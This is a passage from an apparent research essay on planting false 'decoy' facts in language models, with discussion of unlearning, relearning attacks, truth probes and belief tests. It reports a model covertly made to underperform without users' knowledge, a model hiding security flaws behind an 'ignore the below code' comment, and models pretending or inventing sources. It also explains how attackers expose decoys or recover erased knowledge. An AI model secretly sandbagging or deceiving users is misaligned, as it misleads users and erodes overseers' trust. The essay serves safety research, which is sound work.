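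Telling the model about its decoys makes the conflict between honesty and secrecy harder to avoid. An honest model that knows its virology knowledge may be false should say so when someone asks about virology. That would protect innocent users, but it would also warn any attacker whose jailbreak left the model's honesty intact. The developer would then have to announce the decoys to everyone or train the model to keep them secret, which would require it to deceive people.

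### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

No developer has reported deploying decoys in a publicly available model. The closest known case is a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The safeguard secretly made the model less effective at some work on building advanced AI systems, such as designing their training infrastructure.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's original description of the safeguards. When the system detected such a request, it could alter the prompt, adjust the model's activations or apply a small amount of fine-tuning. The model would still answer, and the user would not know about the change. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

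The case for hiding Claude Fable's safeguard resembles the case for decoys, though the safeguard did not plant false facts. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that secrecy probably makes jailbreaking harder by depriving automated attacks of feedback. But secrecy also keeps users from noticing and reporting false alarms, which the developer needs to know about to make the safeguard more accurate. The developer could also extend the safeguard to other subjects without anyone outside noticing.

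Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in general terms, in one part of a 319-page system card, without telling users when it was active. Critics found the passage within hours. The post reports that safety researchers could not tell whether their own work would trigger the safeguard and were very hesitant to use the model. The safeguard restricted only roughly 3 requests in 10,000, but it made them doubt the model's answers in general. A public announcement of decoys might have the same effect.

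*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported criticism from open-model researchers and from safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the release, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It kept the restriction but made it visible. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or, if sent through the API, return a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the detection.

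This is imperfect evidence about how people would react to decoys. Many of the critics worked on AI, and some objected to any restriction on AI research, hidden or not. They might object less to false answers about biological weapons. Even so, Anthropic kept the restriction and dropped the secrecy, which suggests that it found the secrecy harder to defend.

The episode also provides some evidence about Kulveit's concern for the model. Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused apparent distress in the model because its reasoning repeatedly failed. The launched version did not increase apparent distress. In interviews where Anthropic described the safeguards to the model, it preferred the visible version but still had some concerns. A decoy might not cause the same apparent distress, because it changes what a model believes and need not interrupt its reasoning.

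Anthropic had not used the hidden method for biology, even though the potential harm there is greater. From the start, Fable 5 openly sent flagged biology requests to the older model, and Anthropic planned to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's full biological capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic still described Fable 5.1's additional biology safeguards as preventing the model from performing certain tasks.

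## Whether the true knowledge survives beneath the decoy

A model can give a false answer consistently while still holding the true one. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model then used the cube law to solve a physics problem. But when they described both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the real one.

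Gravity is an extreme case, because the false law contradicts so much else the model has learned. With a plausible decoy, a model may give the false answer to both kinds of question, in which case its answers don't show whether it still has the true knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found that a model merely told to pretend that a false claim was true also scored highly on many of their tests of belief. But when a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave it much less often than a model trained on synthetic documents, at least for technical falsehoods and invented events from before the end of its training data. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that researchers can't assume a model believes an implanted fact, because checking this is about as hard as finding out what an ordinary model believes.

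Researchers have therefore looked for surviving knowledge in two other ways, by retraining the model and by reading its activations.

### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. In the thought experiment, a second world differs only in that the WHO was founded in 1949, and a developer in each world trains a model and applies the same unlearning method to it. If the method removes the fact, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from.

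In symbols, *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* is the model's weights after the original training, and *U* is the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0.

The mutual information *I* measures how much the weights reduce uncertainty about the answer. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, weights that reliably encode the right one carry one bit of information about it, which falls to zero once that knowledge is removed.

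The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows some baking can roughly guess a cake's oven temperature, and no method could prevent that without removing general knowledge of baking.

Decoys further complicate this definition, because the developer chooses each falsehood by looking at the truth. If every decoy gave a date one year too late, anyone who knew the rule could recover all the true dates from the weights, even if the training had destroyed every trace of the originals. To prevent this, a developer would have to choose decoys more randomly.

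Some developers don't need to remove hazardous information from a model. Deeb and Roger accept that making it hard enough to reach may be sufficient, but they prefer removal as a goal because researchers have often overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks.

### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Retraining the model on the subject is the obvious test for surviving knowledge, but if the model then answers correctly, it might have recovered the old knowledge or learned the answers from the new training. The number of training steps doesn't show which happened, because there is no reliable figure for how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need.

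Deeb and Roger tested whether facts survive unlearning by using facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They applied an unlearning method to all of the facts, then split them at random into two sets, *T* and *V*. They retrained the model on the correct answers to *T* and tested it on *V*. Learning the year of one event doesn't help the model work out the year of another, so if its score on *V* rises, it must still have had those answers after unlearning. Retraining can recover them because unlearning often teaches a model a general tendency to withhold a kind of fact, and retraining on some of the facts reverses that tendency for the rest.

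Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The three sets of facts were historical events with their years, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP with overlapping ones removed. For each set, 628 items were used for retraining and 157 were held out for testing. Unlearning used plain sentences and retraining used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by suppressing one format. The reported results are the best from six learning rates and up to six passes through the data, since an attacker would also choose the settings that worked best.

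A fourth set contained randomly generated names and birthdays, as a check on the method. A model that had no earlier training on these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on *V* after retraining on *T*, compared with 25% for guessing, so the retraining taught it very little about the held-out facts. Most of the six-point gain could be chance, because the margin of error for these scores is up to 5.5 points and the researchers kept the best of many runs.

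### Training on incorrect answers

Besides gradient difference and RMU, whose losses appeared earlier, the study tested a third unlearning method, Random Incorrect Answer, which is the closest precursor to decoys. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers wrote a plain sentence for every wrong option, such as one dating the WHO's founding to 1949, and trained the model on these sentences in the ordinary way.

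Three unlearning methods, including training on incorrect answers, were each adjusted so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. Within that limit, training on incorrect answers lowered accuracy on the target facts the least. Retraining then recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for all three methods, on every set of facts the model had learned in pretraining.

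The knowledge survived even without the limit on collateral damage. In one test on the historical events, the researchers strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the years.

This is a bad sign for decoys, but Random Incorrect Answer was a crude version of the idea. It gave the model several contradictory falsehoods about each fact, in sentences with no supporting story. Training on consistent decoy documents should make the false answer much more stable, but it doesn't directly penalise the true one either.

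The results were different for the birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. Retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, but most of it after RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would recover about 26%, so gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had left little for retraining to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse.

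If they are right, a test of decoys has to use facts the model learned in pretraining, or it will make decoys look more thorough than they are. The decoy would also be more fragile than the true knowledge. A developer adds the decoy in fine-tuning, on top of what the model learned in pretraining, and further training might remove it first.

### How to read a recovery rate

Deeb and Roger calculate

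recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining).

Suppose the original model scores 75% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 66%. The recovery rate is 66/75, or 0.88. A model that only guessed would score 25%, for a recovery rate of 25/75, or 0.33, so 0.33 would be a complete success for the unlearning method in this example.

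Subtracting correct guesses better measures how much knowledge came back. In the example, the result is (66 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 82%. This is slightly below the recovery rate, but it still means that the unlearning hid most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

A high recovery rate shows that the knowledge survived, but a low one doesn't prove that it is gone, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a moderately difficult case by building a model known to still contain the hidden facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays until it got 98% of them right. Then they changed only the second half to suppress some people's birthdays while preserving others'. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test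 can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, though perhaps not the most selective kind.

### One hundred false facts

Fabien Roger, who worked on both this study and the April 2025 decoy experiment, proposed a similar test for implanted falsehoods. Researchers would teach a model 100 false facts, use 50 of them to train it to distinguish true from false, and then test it on the other 50.

Roger thought that the questions in the April 2025 experiment gave decent evidence about what those models believed, but doubted that such questions would work on powerful models that understand their situation. Such a model might repeat the planted claims when asked about them and still be able to tell that they are false. Roger expects a small amount of direct training to be very efficient at making a model use whatever knowledge it has. Wang and colleagues did not run the test, but Roger predicted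 that the April 2025 models would fail it, just as the models trained on incorrect answers had failed the earlier one.

Suppose the test covers 50 held-out facts, and for each one the model must choose between the true version and the false one. A model that can't distinguish them would get about 25 right, and would have less than a 2% chance of getting 33 or more. A score of 40 would be strong evidence that the decoys were detectable.

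However, detecting a decoy is easier than recovering the truth. A model might learn that 220°C is a planted temperature because all the planted claims have something in common, without being able to give the real one, 150°C. Detection would still help an attacker, who could look up only the suspicious claims.

To train a model to recognise its decoys, an attacker must also have examples, probably found by checking the model's answers against reliable sources. The attack therefore becomes easier the more widely a developer uses decoys. A model with four decoys provides very few examples, while one with thousands provides plenty, including decoys about less sensitive facts that anyone can look up in a textbook.

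### Probes trained to catch planted falsehoods

The closest test so far is by Slocum and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the model's activations instead of retraining the model itself. A truth probe takes the list of activations **a** that a statement produces at one layer and calculates

*p*(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**a** + *b*)).

A linear probe learns to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. If the probe classifies a planted claim as false, the activations contain some sign that the claim differs from real knowledge, whatever the model says in its answers.

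Slocum and colleagues first trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false statements. These probes usually classified the planted claims as true and the real facts as false, except for the most absurd claims. Wang and colleagues had found much the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a simpler probe trained on correct and incorrect Spanish translations. But this is weak evidence that the model has lost the true knowledge. The probes made the same errors just as often when Slocum and colleagues only stated the false claim in the system prompt, and models given a claim that way tended to abandon it when challenged.

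The researchers then made the test harder for the planted claims by training the probe on other planted claims. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 ordinary facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The 20 true implanted facts stopped the probe from succeeding just by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents.

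These adversarial probes detected most of the held-out falsehoods, but they missed all the invented events dated after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to the BRICS group in January 2025. They also missed three of the five invented events dated before the cutoff.

The later events are weak evidence about whether a decoy can hide the truth, because the model had never learned what really happened. The earlier events are better evidence, since the training data probably included the truth about them, but there are only three. The probes detected the technical falsehoods, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Those are the most similar to decoys about weapons, which would also have to replace technical knowledge from pretraining.

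Slocum and colleagues point out that a planted claim can look different inside a model for reasons unrelated to disbelief. One of the adversarial probes they analysed relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on this difference. A cookery column that keeps calling 450°F a surprising discovery, for example, would create such a difference. A developer could perhaps avoid it by having the documents state the false temperature matter-of-factly.

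Retraining might still undo the falsehoods that the probes failed to detect. A linear probe reads the activations at one layer, so it can miss knowledge that is in the weights but not active. Deeb and Roger note that probes find little in models treated with RMU, yet jailbreaks can still extract the supposedly erased knowledge. Roger's test would let training change the whole model, so it could find knowledge that a probe can't.

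### Training on unrelated material

The one retraining result for decoy-like claims is encouraging, since the falsehoods that Wang and colleagues implanted survived further training on unrelated mathematics.

Some erasure methods fail even this easy test. According to Shankar and colleagues, an earlier team restored most of an RMU-treated model's hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. The same team removed certain directions from the model's activations, without changing any weights, and its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. A decoy therefore seems less likely than RMU's unlearning to be undone by accident when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own files.

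A deliberate attack differs from training on unrelated material. Mathematics transcripts never mention cakes, so training on them does little to change the model's answer from 450°F to 350°F. An attacker would use accurate baking texts, and every mention of an oven temperature in them would push the model away from the decoy. If the true temperature is still in the weights, the model may need only a little of this training to return to it, and the same training may expose other decoys that the texts never mention. Wang and colleagues did not test such an attack. The corrupted papers in *Deep Ignorance* slowed one only slightly, if at all, but filtering had already removed most of the true information from the training data.

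### Relearning in 2026

The competing approach has improved since Deeb and Roger's study. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues repeated the retraining test on Llama-3.1-8B and suggested why so many methods fail.

A model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, which many different texts share, and that retraining easily reverses those changes, often by more than 90%. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction *k* that an attacker reverses is about

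1 − exp(−*c* *σ*ₖ² *N*),

where *σ*ₖ² is the variance along that direction, *N* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose the attacker trains long enough to reverse 95% of the change along one direction, which makes the exponent about −3. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03, and the attacker reverses only 3%.

Their method removes the high-variance directions from the unlearning loss, so training has to change the others. It works best with two existing techniques. One pushes the outputs of some internal layers away from their original values, and the other filters out the easily reversed part of each training update. The table compares this combination with RMU. The last column shows the share of above-chance accuracy that retraining restored, assuming guessing scores 25%.

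| Facts | Original accuracy | Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Knowledge restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| | | Combination | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 64% |
| | | Combination | 22.8% | 26.4% | 4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 91% |
| | | Combination | 25.9% | 30.9% | 14% |

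The combination also lowered the model's MMLU score far less than RMU did. The score fell from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7% with the combination, and to between 45.5% and 56.8% with RMU.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also reports strong resistance to retraining. After ordinary unlearning with NPO, Zephyr-7B answered 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Three passes of retraining raised this to 51%, and an attack with 60 training samples raised it to 63%, close to the model's original score. A version with the paper's added protection still scored 26% after three passes of retraining.

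Other new methods have done less well. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that beat seven others on forgetting and general performance, but a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material still weakened its resistance. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO or teaching the model to say "I don't know", but less well than a model that never saw the data. Both tests used TOFU, a collection of invented facts that models learn through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's birthday results suggest that such facts may be easier to remove than real knowledge.

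The best results deserve some caution too, because the people who designed the defences also chose the attacks. Deeb and Roger examined an earlier method that was supposed to resist fine-tuning, and recovered the knowledge by searching more widely for a suitable learning rate and length of training. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and their method is sensitive to its settings. After retraining, accuracy on the biology questions was 26.4% when they had removed eight directions from the loss, but 36.7% when they had removed only two.

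Even so, the best erasure methods have now passed a version of the test that no one has yet run on decoys. A developer might also combine the two by erasing the truth and then planting the decoy, so that an attacker who removed the decoy would find little underneath. None of these studies tried that, but *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that a method for resisting retraining worked at a weaker setting if the researchers first applied gradient difference, an erasure method.

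### An experiment that would settle it for decoys

A decisive experiment would combine Deeb and Roger's test with properly made decoys. Researchers would start with several hundred harmless, independent facts that a model had learned in pretraining and nobody could guess. They would use synthetic document fine-tuning to plant a decoy for each fact, until the model reliably gave the false answers. Then they would retrain it on the true answers for some of the facts and test it on the rest.

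At Slocum and colleagues' prices, documents for 785 facts, the number in each of Deeb and Roger's sets, would cost a manageable $16,000 or so. A smaller experiment would cost less but be less conclusive. The standard error on a score near 33% is almost seven percentage points with 50 held-out facts and less than four with 157.

Each question should offer the truth, the decoy and two other wrong answers. Retraining may teach the model to reject its planted answers, even about facts it hasn't been retrained on. A model that has lost the true knowledge would then guess among the other three options and be right 33% of the time instead of 25%. If the original score was 75%, a recovery rate of 0.44 (33% divided by 75%) would be consistent with no surviving knowledge.

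If the model chose the true answer about 70% of the time after retraining, the decoys would have only hidden the knowledge, and they would offer little protection on an open-weight model. A score near 33%, with choices spread evenly over the three answers other than the decoy, would suggest that the model had lost the true knowledge but that the decoys were easy to expose. If the model still chose the decoys, they would have withstood this attack, but the researchers would need to try longer training and different learning rates before concluding that the truth was unrecoverable.

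Researchers should put three other models through the same retraining as the ordinary decoy model. One would have the facts erased by the best current method, and another would have them erased before the researchers planted the decoys. The third would have the same decoys but would never have learned the facts, because the researchers had filtered them out of its pretraining data. If the ordinary decoy model did no better than the third model after retraining, its earlier knowledge would be giving the attacker no measurable help.

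## Whether attackers or the model itself would see through a decoy

When an attacker can only prompt a closed model and can't retrain it, a decoy fails if the model identifies its own answer as false and corrects it, or if the attacker notices the error. Researchers have studied self-correction by the model in some detail, but have hardly studied whether attackers notice the errors.

### Four tests of belief

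Wang and colleagues used four tests to measure how firmly a model held an implanted claim. They generated the questions from a description of the false world and a description of the real one.

- *MCQ Knowledge*: the model answers a multiple-choice question with four options, one of which matches the false claim, and the true answer may be missing.
- *MCQ Distinguish*: the model answers a multiple-choice question in which one option states the truth and another the falsehood.
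- *Open-Ended Belief*: the model answers an open question, and a second language model judges which version the answer fits better.
- *Generative Distinguish*: the model reads both descriptions in full and reasons about which is more likely to be true.

The fourth and last test is the hardest because it suggests to the model that something may be false and lets it reason. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity passed the third test but failed the fourth. Scores on the fourth test fell steadily as the implanted claims became less plausible.

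A decoy might work even if the model would reject it on reflection. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model scored near zero on the fourth test, but when instructed to hide security flaws in its code, it still sometimes added the comment. Similarly, an attacker who asks for a recipe and takes the first answer may get the decoy, even if the model would reject it when asked to reconsider.

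But a suspicious attacker can ask the model to reconsider its answer. A rival baker, for example, could list five oven temperatures and ask the model to argue for the most likely one. A decoy therefore has to do reasonably well on the fourth test too.

### Technical falsehoods under pressure

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The five closest to decoys were "subtle" technical falsehoods, which sound plausible but contradict what is known. One was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers classed baking cakes at 450°F as "egregious", along with inverse-cube gravity, so it is a harder case than a well-designed decoy would be.

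The models applied the subtle claims well beyond direct questions. When asked to improve a failing trading program, the model with the Fibonacci claim built the idea into its code and cited the invented researcher credited with it. The researchers also asked for rough numerical estimates that depended indirectly on a claim. For the cake claim, they asked about a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out at their usual temperature. The models often reasoned from the false claims in these estimates too.

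These results alone don't show firm belief, because a model that had only read the claim in its system prompt did about as well. In a four-turn debate, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions and tried to talk both kinds of model out of the claim. The prompted models often gave way, but the models trained on synthetic documents mostly held their position and often argued back with details from the universe context. When asked what was wrong with a passage that contained the false claim, the trained models also usually failed to find it, except for the least plausible claims.

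Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken implanted false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims, two of them subtle, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They lengthened its reasoning to as many as 1,200 tokens in four ways, such as asking for 30 separate steps or telling it to think for a full working day. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on the implanted 450°F.

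This is good evidence that a model of that generation won't easily reject a plausible decoy by reasoning about it. But the sample of subtle claims was small, and none concerned a dangerous procedure. The researchers also stopped at 1,200 tokens because Qwen began to repeat itself, so the experiment can't show what a model would find if it could reason productively for much longer.

### Belief or pretence

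High scores on the four tests may not show that a model believes the false information. In one replication, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four after simply being told to pretend that honey spoils quickly, though it presumably still knew that honey keeps for years. Researchers who refine their training method to raise these scores may therefore be teaching the model to pretend more convincingly.

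Slocum and colleagues tried a similar instruction and got a different result. Their model told to pretend did well on direct questions but poorly when it had to compare the true and false accounts, whereas the model trained on documents did much better on plausible claims. The claims or the wording of the instruction may explain the different results. The two kinds of model also behaved differently in the scenarios, described earlier, where a false answer would cause real harm. However, some models will give harmful answers while openly playing a role, which weakens that test.

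Another reply comes from the model's activations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations partway through a model's layers into the words they point towards. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In an unaltered Qwen3-8B, these words appeared strongly when the prompt contained a false claim. In a copy trained on documents about the claim, they barely appeared for that claim but still appeared for other false ones. This is hard to explain if the trained model was only pretending. It doesn't prove that the truth is gone, since adversarial truth probes picked up differences for most technical falsehoods.

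A decoy is safer with a model that believes it than with one that only pretends to. Pretending would be enough if no prompt could end it, and a model trained to avoid harm would even have a reason to keep pretending, because on a dangerous subject the false answer is the safe one. But a jailbreak works by overcoming the model's reluctance to help with harm, so it could get the true answer from a model that was pretending, but not from one that believed the decoy.

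### Stronger models

Larger models are no harder to mislead, within the range researchers have tested. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, and belief in the claims stayed level or rose with size. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from the same amount of training text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, held the claims more strongly than its two smaller versions, although they had to train it on example conversations instead of documents.

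Knowing about the technique didn't help the models resist it either. The researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 rewordings of Anthropic's original post before implanting the claims, and the claims took hold as well as they did in models without this training.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) is more cautious, because more capable models have firmer prior knowledge and are better at introspection, which could make false beliefs harder to install. Its experiments used models with at most 27 billion weights. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models endorsed the implanted view but still misbehaved after later training, which is another reason for caution.

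A false procedure may be especially vulnerable to a model that reasons well, because physical laws connect its parts. Suppose a cake's centre starts at 20°C and has to reach 95°C. If the surface takes on the oven's temperature at once, a standard approximation for heat flowing into a slab gives

(*T*_oven − *T*_centre)/(*T*_oven − 20) ≈ (4/π) e^(−*kt*),

where *t* is the baking time and *k* depends on the batter and its depth. Solving for *kt* gives 0.90 at 175°C and 0.68 at 230°C, so the hotter oven shortens the baking by only about a quarter. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C, which would make the crust brown about 45 times faster. The cake burns before the middle is done.

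A model could work out that the decoy is false without remembering any recipes, because the decoy documents changed its beliefs about cakes but not its knowledge of heat. Falsifying the physics as well would make the false account much less plausible and would spoil the model's answers about everything else that involves heat.

Other facts are safer to replace with decoys because nobody can derive them from general laws. Bakers learn how long a particular batter should rest by trying it, and no general law contradicts a wrong answer of two hours. Decoys would therefore probably go undetected longest when they replace details that people know only from experiment.

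So far, models seldom use their general knowledge to detect false information they have been trained to believe. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question firmly held beliefs, and that later training might change this. Even without that change, an attacker might be able to expose a decoy by asking the model to do the heat calculation step by step. Nobody has tested how well decoys work against such prompts.

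### Comparing answers and noticing failures

An attacker can check one model's answer against those of others. Suppose a rival baker asks two other models without decoys. Each gives the right oven temperature 80% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong values. The chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance that both give the same wrong value is 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.4%. If they agree, their answer has a 64/64.4, or about 99%, chance of being correct, and the baker can reject the decoy by majority vote.

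Real models learn from many of the same web pages and share some errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently. Some may also refuse to answer or lack the information. Developers could prevent attackers from finding decoys by comparing models if they all planted the same ones, but they would have to share the secret decoys with each other, and older open-weight models would still give the original answers. O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by only six to twelve months. A decoy in the best closed model would therefore mainly protect knowledge that open-weight models lack.

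The model may also reveal its decoys. Slocum and colleagues found that models often mentioned the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. The surprised tone of the synthetic documents probably caused this, and a developer could avoid that tone.

References can also reveal a decoy. One of Slocum and colleagues' training conversations supports 450°F by citing a real textbook, *Professional Baking*, which a reader could check. A developer could leave references out of the documents, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that models with false beliefs also invent supporting authorities. An attacker who searches for a nonexistent expert will become suspicious.

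Finally, the attacker may find the error by following the instructions. A decoy delays people most when the error shows up late and looks like a mistake in some other step. If a false recipe sets the oven to 230°C, the kitchen fills with smoke within the hour and the baker knows what to change. But if it doesn't let the batter rest long enough, the only sign may be a poor texture at the end, which could have many causes.

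### Models that can search

Arguments rarely dislodged an implanted belief, but showing the model a document with the true facts did. Slocum and colleagues wrote the start of a model's answer so that it appeared to have searched the web and found a full account of the true facts. The model's belief in the false claim then fell sharply. The same account had less effect when it came from a user, and the least when it appeared in the system prompt.

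For most types of claim, an unaltered model shown a search result supporting the falsehood moved towards the falsehood about as readily as the altered model had moved towards the truth. Both models were relying on what they had apparently found online. The search result had therefore not necessarily revived a buried memory in the altered model, but an attacker would get the right answer whether or not it had.

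Data filtering has the same weakness, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in their prompts. A decoy might do slightly better, because the model could answer from the false information it learned instead of the prompt, but the search experiment suggests that it usually won't.

If the true procedure is online, a decoy does little to stop anyone whose model can search for it. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous pages from the search results, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control what people connect to it. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, helped when the attacker supplied the information, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who also retrained the model.

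### The trade-off between plausibility and safety

A decoy has to be close enough to the truth for people to believe it but wrong enough not to work. Suppose the secret cake bakes at 150°C and the developer is choosing a false temperature. The percentages below are invented.

| Temperature in the decoy | Chance the rival believes it | Chance the cake fails | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155°C | 99% | 5% | 5% |
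| 180°C | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| 220°C | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 400°C | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The best choice is somewhere in the middle, and even that fails more than a third of the time. It is also hard to find, because it depends on how much the attacker knows and the developer can't run the dangerous experiment to see whether the false version works.

A wildly wrong decoy is likely to fail with the model as well as with attackers. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable each false claim seemed to the model before training, and found that more probable claims tended to hold up better afterwards, with correlations of about 0.6 on most tests.

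Procedures with many steps make the problem worse. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, the developer falsifies *m* of them, and the attacker has a 5% chance of noticing each false one. The chance of noticing at least one is

1 − 0.95^*m*.

If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of spotting each false step in a ten-step procedure, a decoy with one false step has a 5% chance of being detected, but it gives the attacker nine true steps and only one to repair. Making all ten steps false leaves the attacker with nothing useful but raises the chance of detection to 40%. An expert who spots each false step half the time would almost certainly notice at least one of the ten, and would then distrust the rest. But experts already know many of the true steps, so decoys were always more likely to work on novices.

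The trade-off is milder for procedures that tolerate very little error. If a process fails when the temperature is 5°C too high, a decoy could be almost indistinguishable from the truth and still not work. Finding those sensitive points takes someone who understands the real procedure well. A list of them would itself be hazardous, because an attacker could use it to see exactly which details to check.

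### Grading by experts and trials with novices

No published experiment has measured whether people believe decoys about dangerous subjects. Specialists with the right clearance could start by privately grading a mix of real answers, decoys and ordinary model errors, without knowing which was which. They would judge whether each answer would work and whether a beginner would notice a problem. They would also mark any true steps left in each decoy. This would show whether any decoys are both convincing and safe, and how much expertise it takes to write them.

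Trials with novices would have to use a harmless task that is difficult and slow to check, such as making an unusual cheese. Researchers could randomly assign people to a model that refuses, one that says it doesn't know, or one with a decoy. Everyone should have access to the web and other models, as an attacker would. The researchers would record who succeeded and how long people pursued a false method. If 50% of people succeeded with the model that refuses and 30% with the decoy model, a trial would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

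Researchers should tell some of the people given the decoy model that it may contain false information, because real attackers can read about the technique. They could also vary how far the decoys depart from the truth, which would let them replace the invented percentages in the table with measured ones.

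## Whether decoys damage legitimate science and mislead harmless users

A decoy that convinces an attacker will probably convince a harmless user too. Most people who ask about poisons, viruses or explosives have ordinary reasons, such as treating a patient or passing an exam. A decoy could mislead them if they ask about the falsified fact itself, or if the falsehood spreads within the model and corrupts its answers to questions the developer never meant to affect.

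### Why a falsehood might spread

Dangerous and ordinary science share many facts. The secret cake needs to rest overnight because starch absorbs water slowly, which also matters for bread and custard. A doctor treating a poisoning needs some of the same knowledge about the poison as the person who made it.

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) adds to the risk because models apply the claims it plants to related questions, which is why researchers value it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking models about the consequences of a planted claim without mentioning the claim. For the cake baked at 450°F, they asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial kitchens. Some claims affected much more distant topics. A false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. A decoy needs to generalise to some extent because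 attackers may ask indirectly, but a kitchen manager writing a safety policy may then get an answer based on the same falsehood.

Switching languages doesn't avoid the decoy either. Wang and colleagues translated their tests of belief into several other languages and got roughly the same results. This is useful against an attacker who switches languages, but it also means the decoy can mislead harmless users in all those languages.

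### Exam scores after planting decoys

Wang and colleagues checked whether their decoys about ricin and methamphetamine had damaged the models' knowledge of ordinary chemistry. Scores on the college chemistry section of MMLU, the general exam, did not fall. A preliminary investigation also suggested that decoys did not make models less reliable on related harmless topics, though the researchers said this needed more study.

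Wang and colleagues also ran a wider set of tests on models with implanted claims, including general knowledge, graduate-level science, school mathematics and following instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B lost very little, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got much worse. They attributed this to how they had to train it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only conversations, so they presented each document as the assistant's reply to a short tag. This implanted the claims more firmly but did more damage to the model's other abilities.

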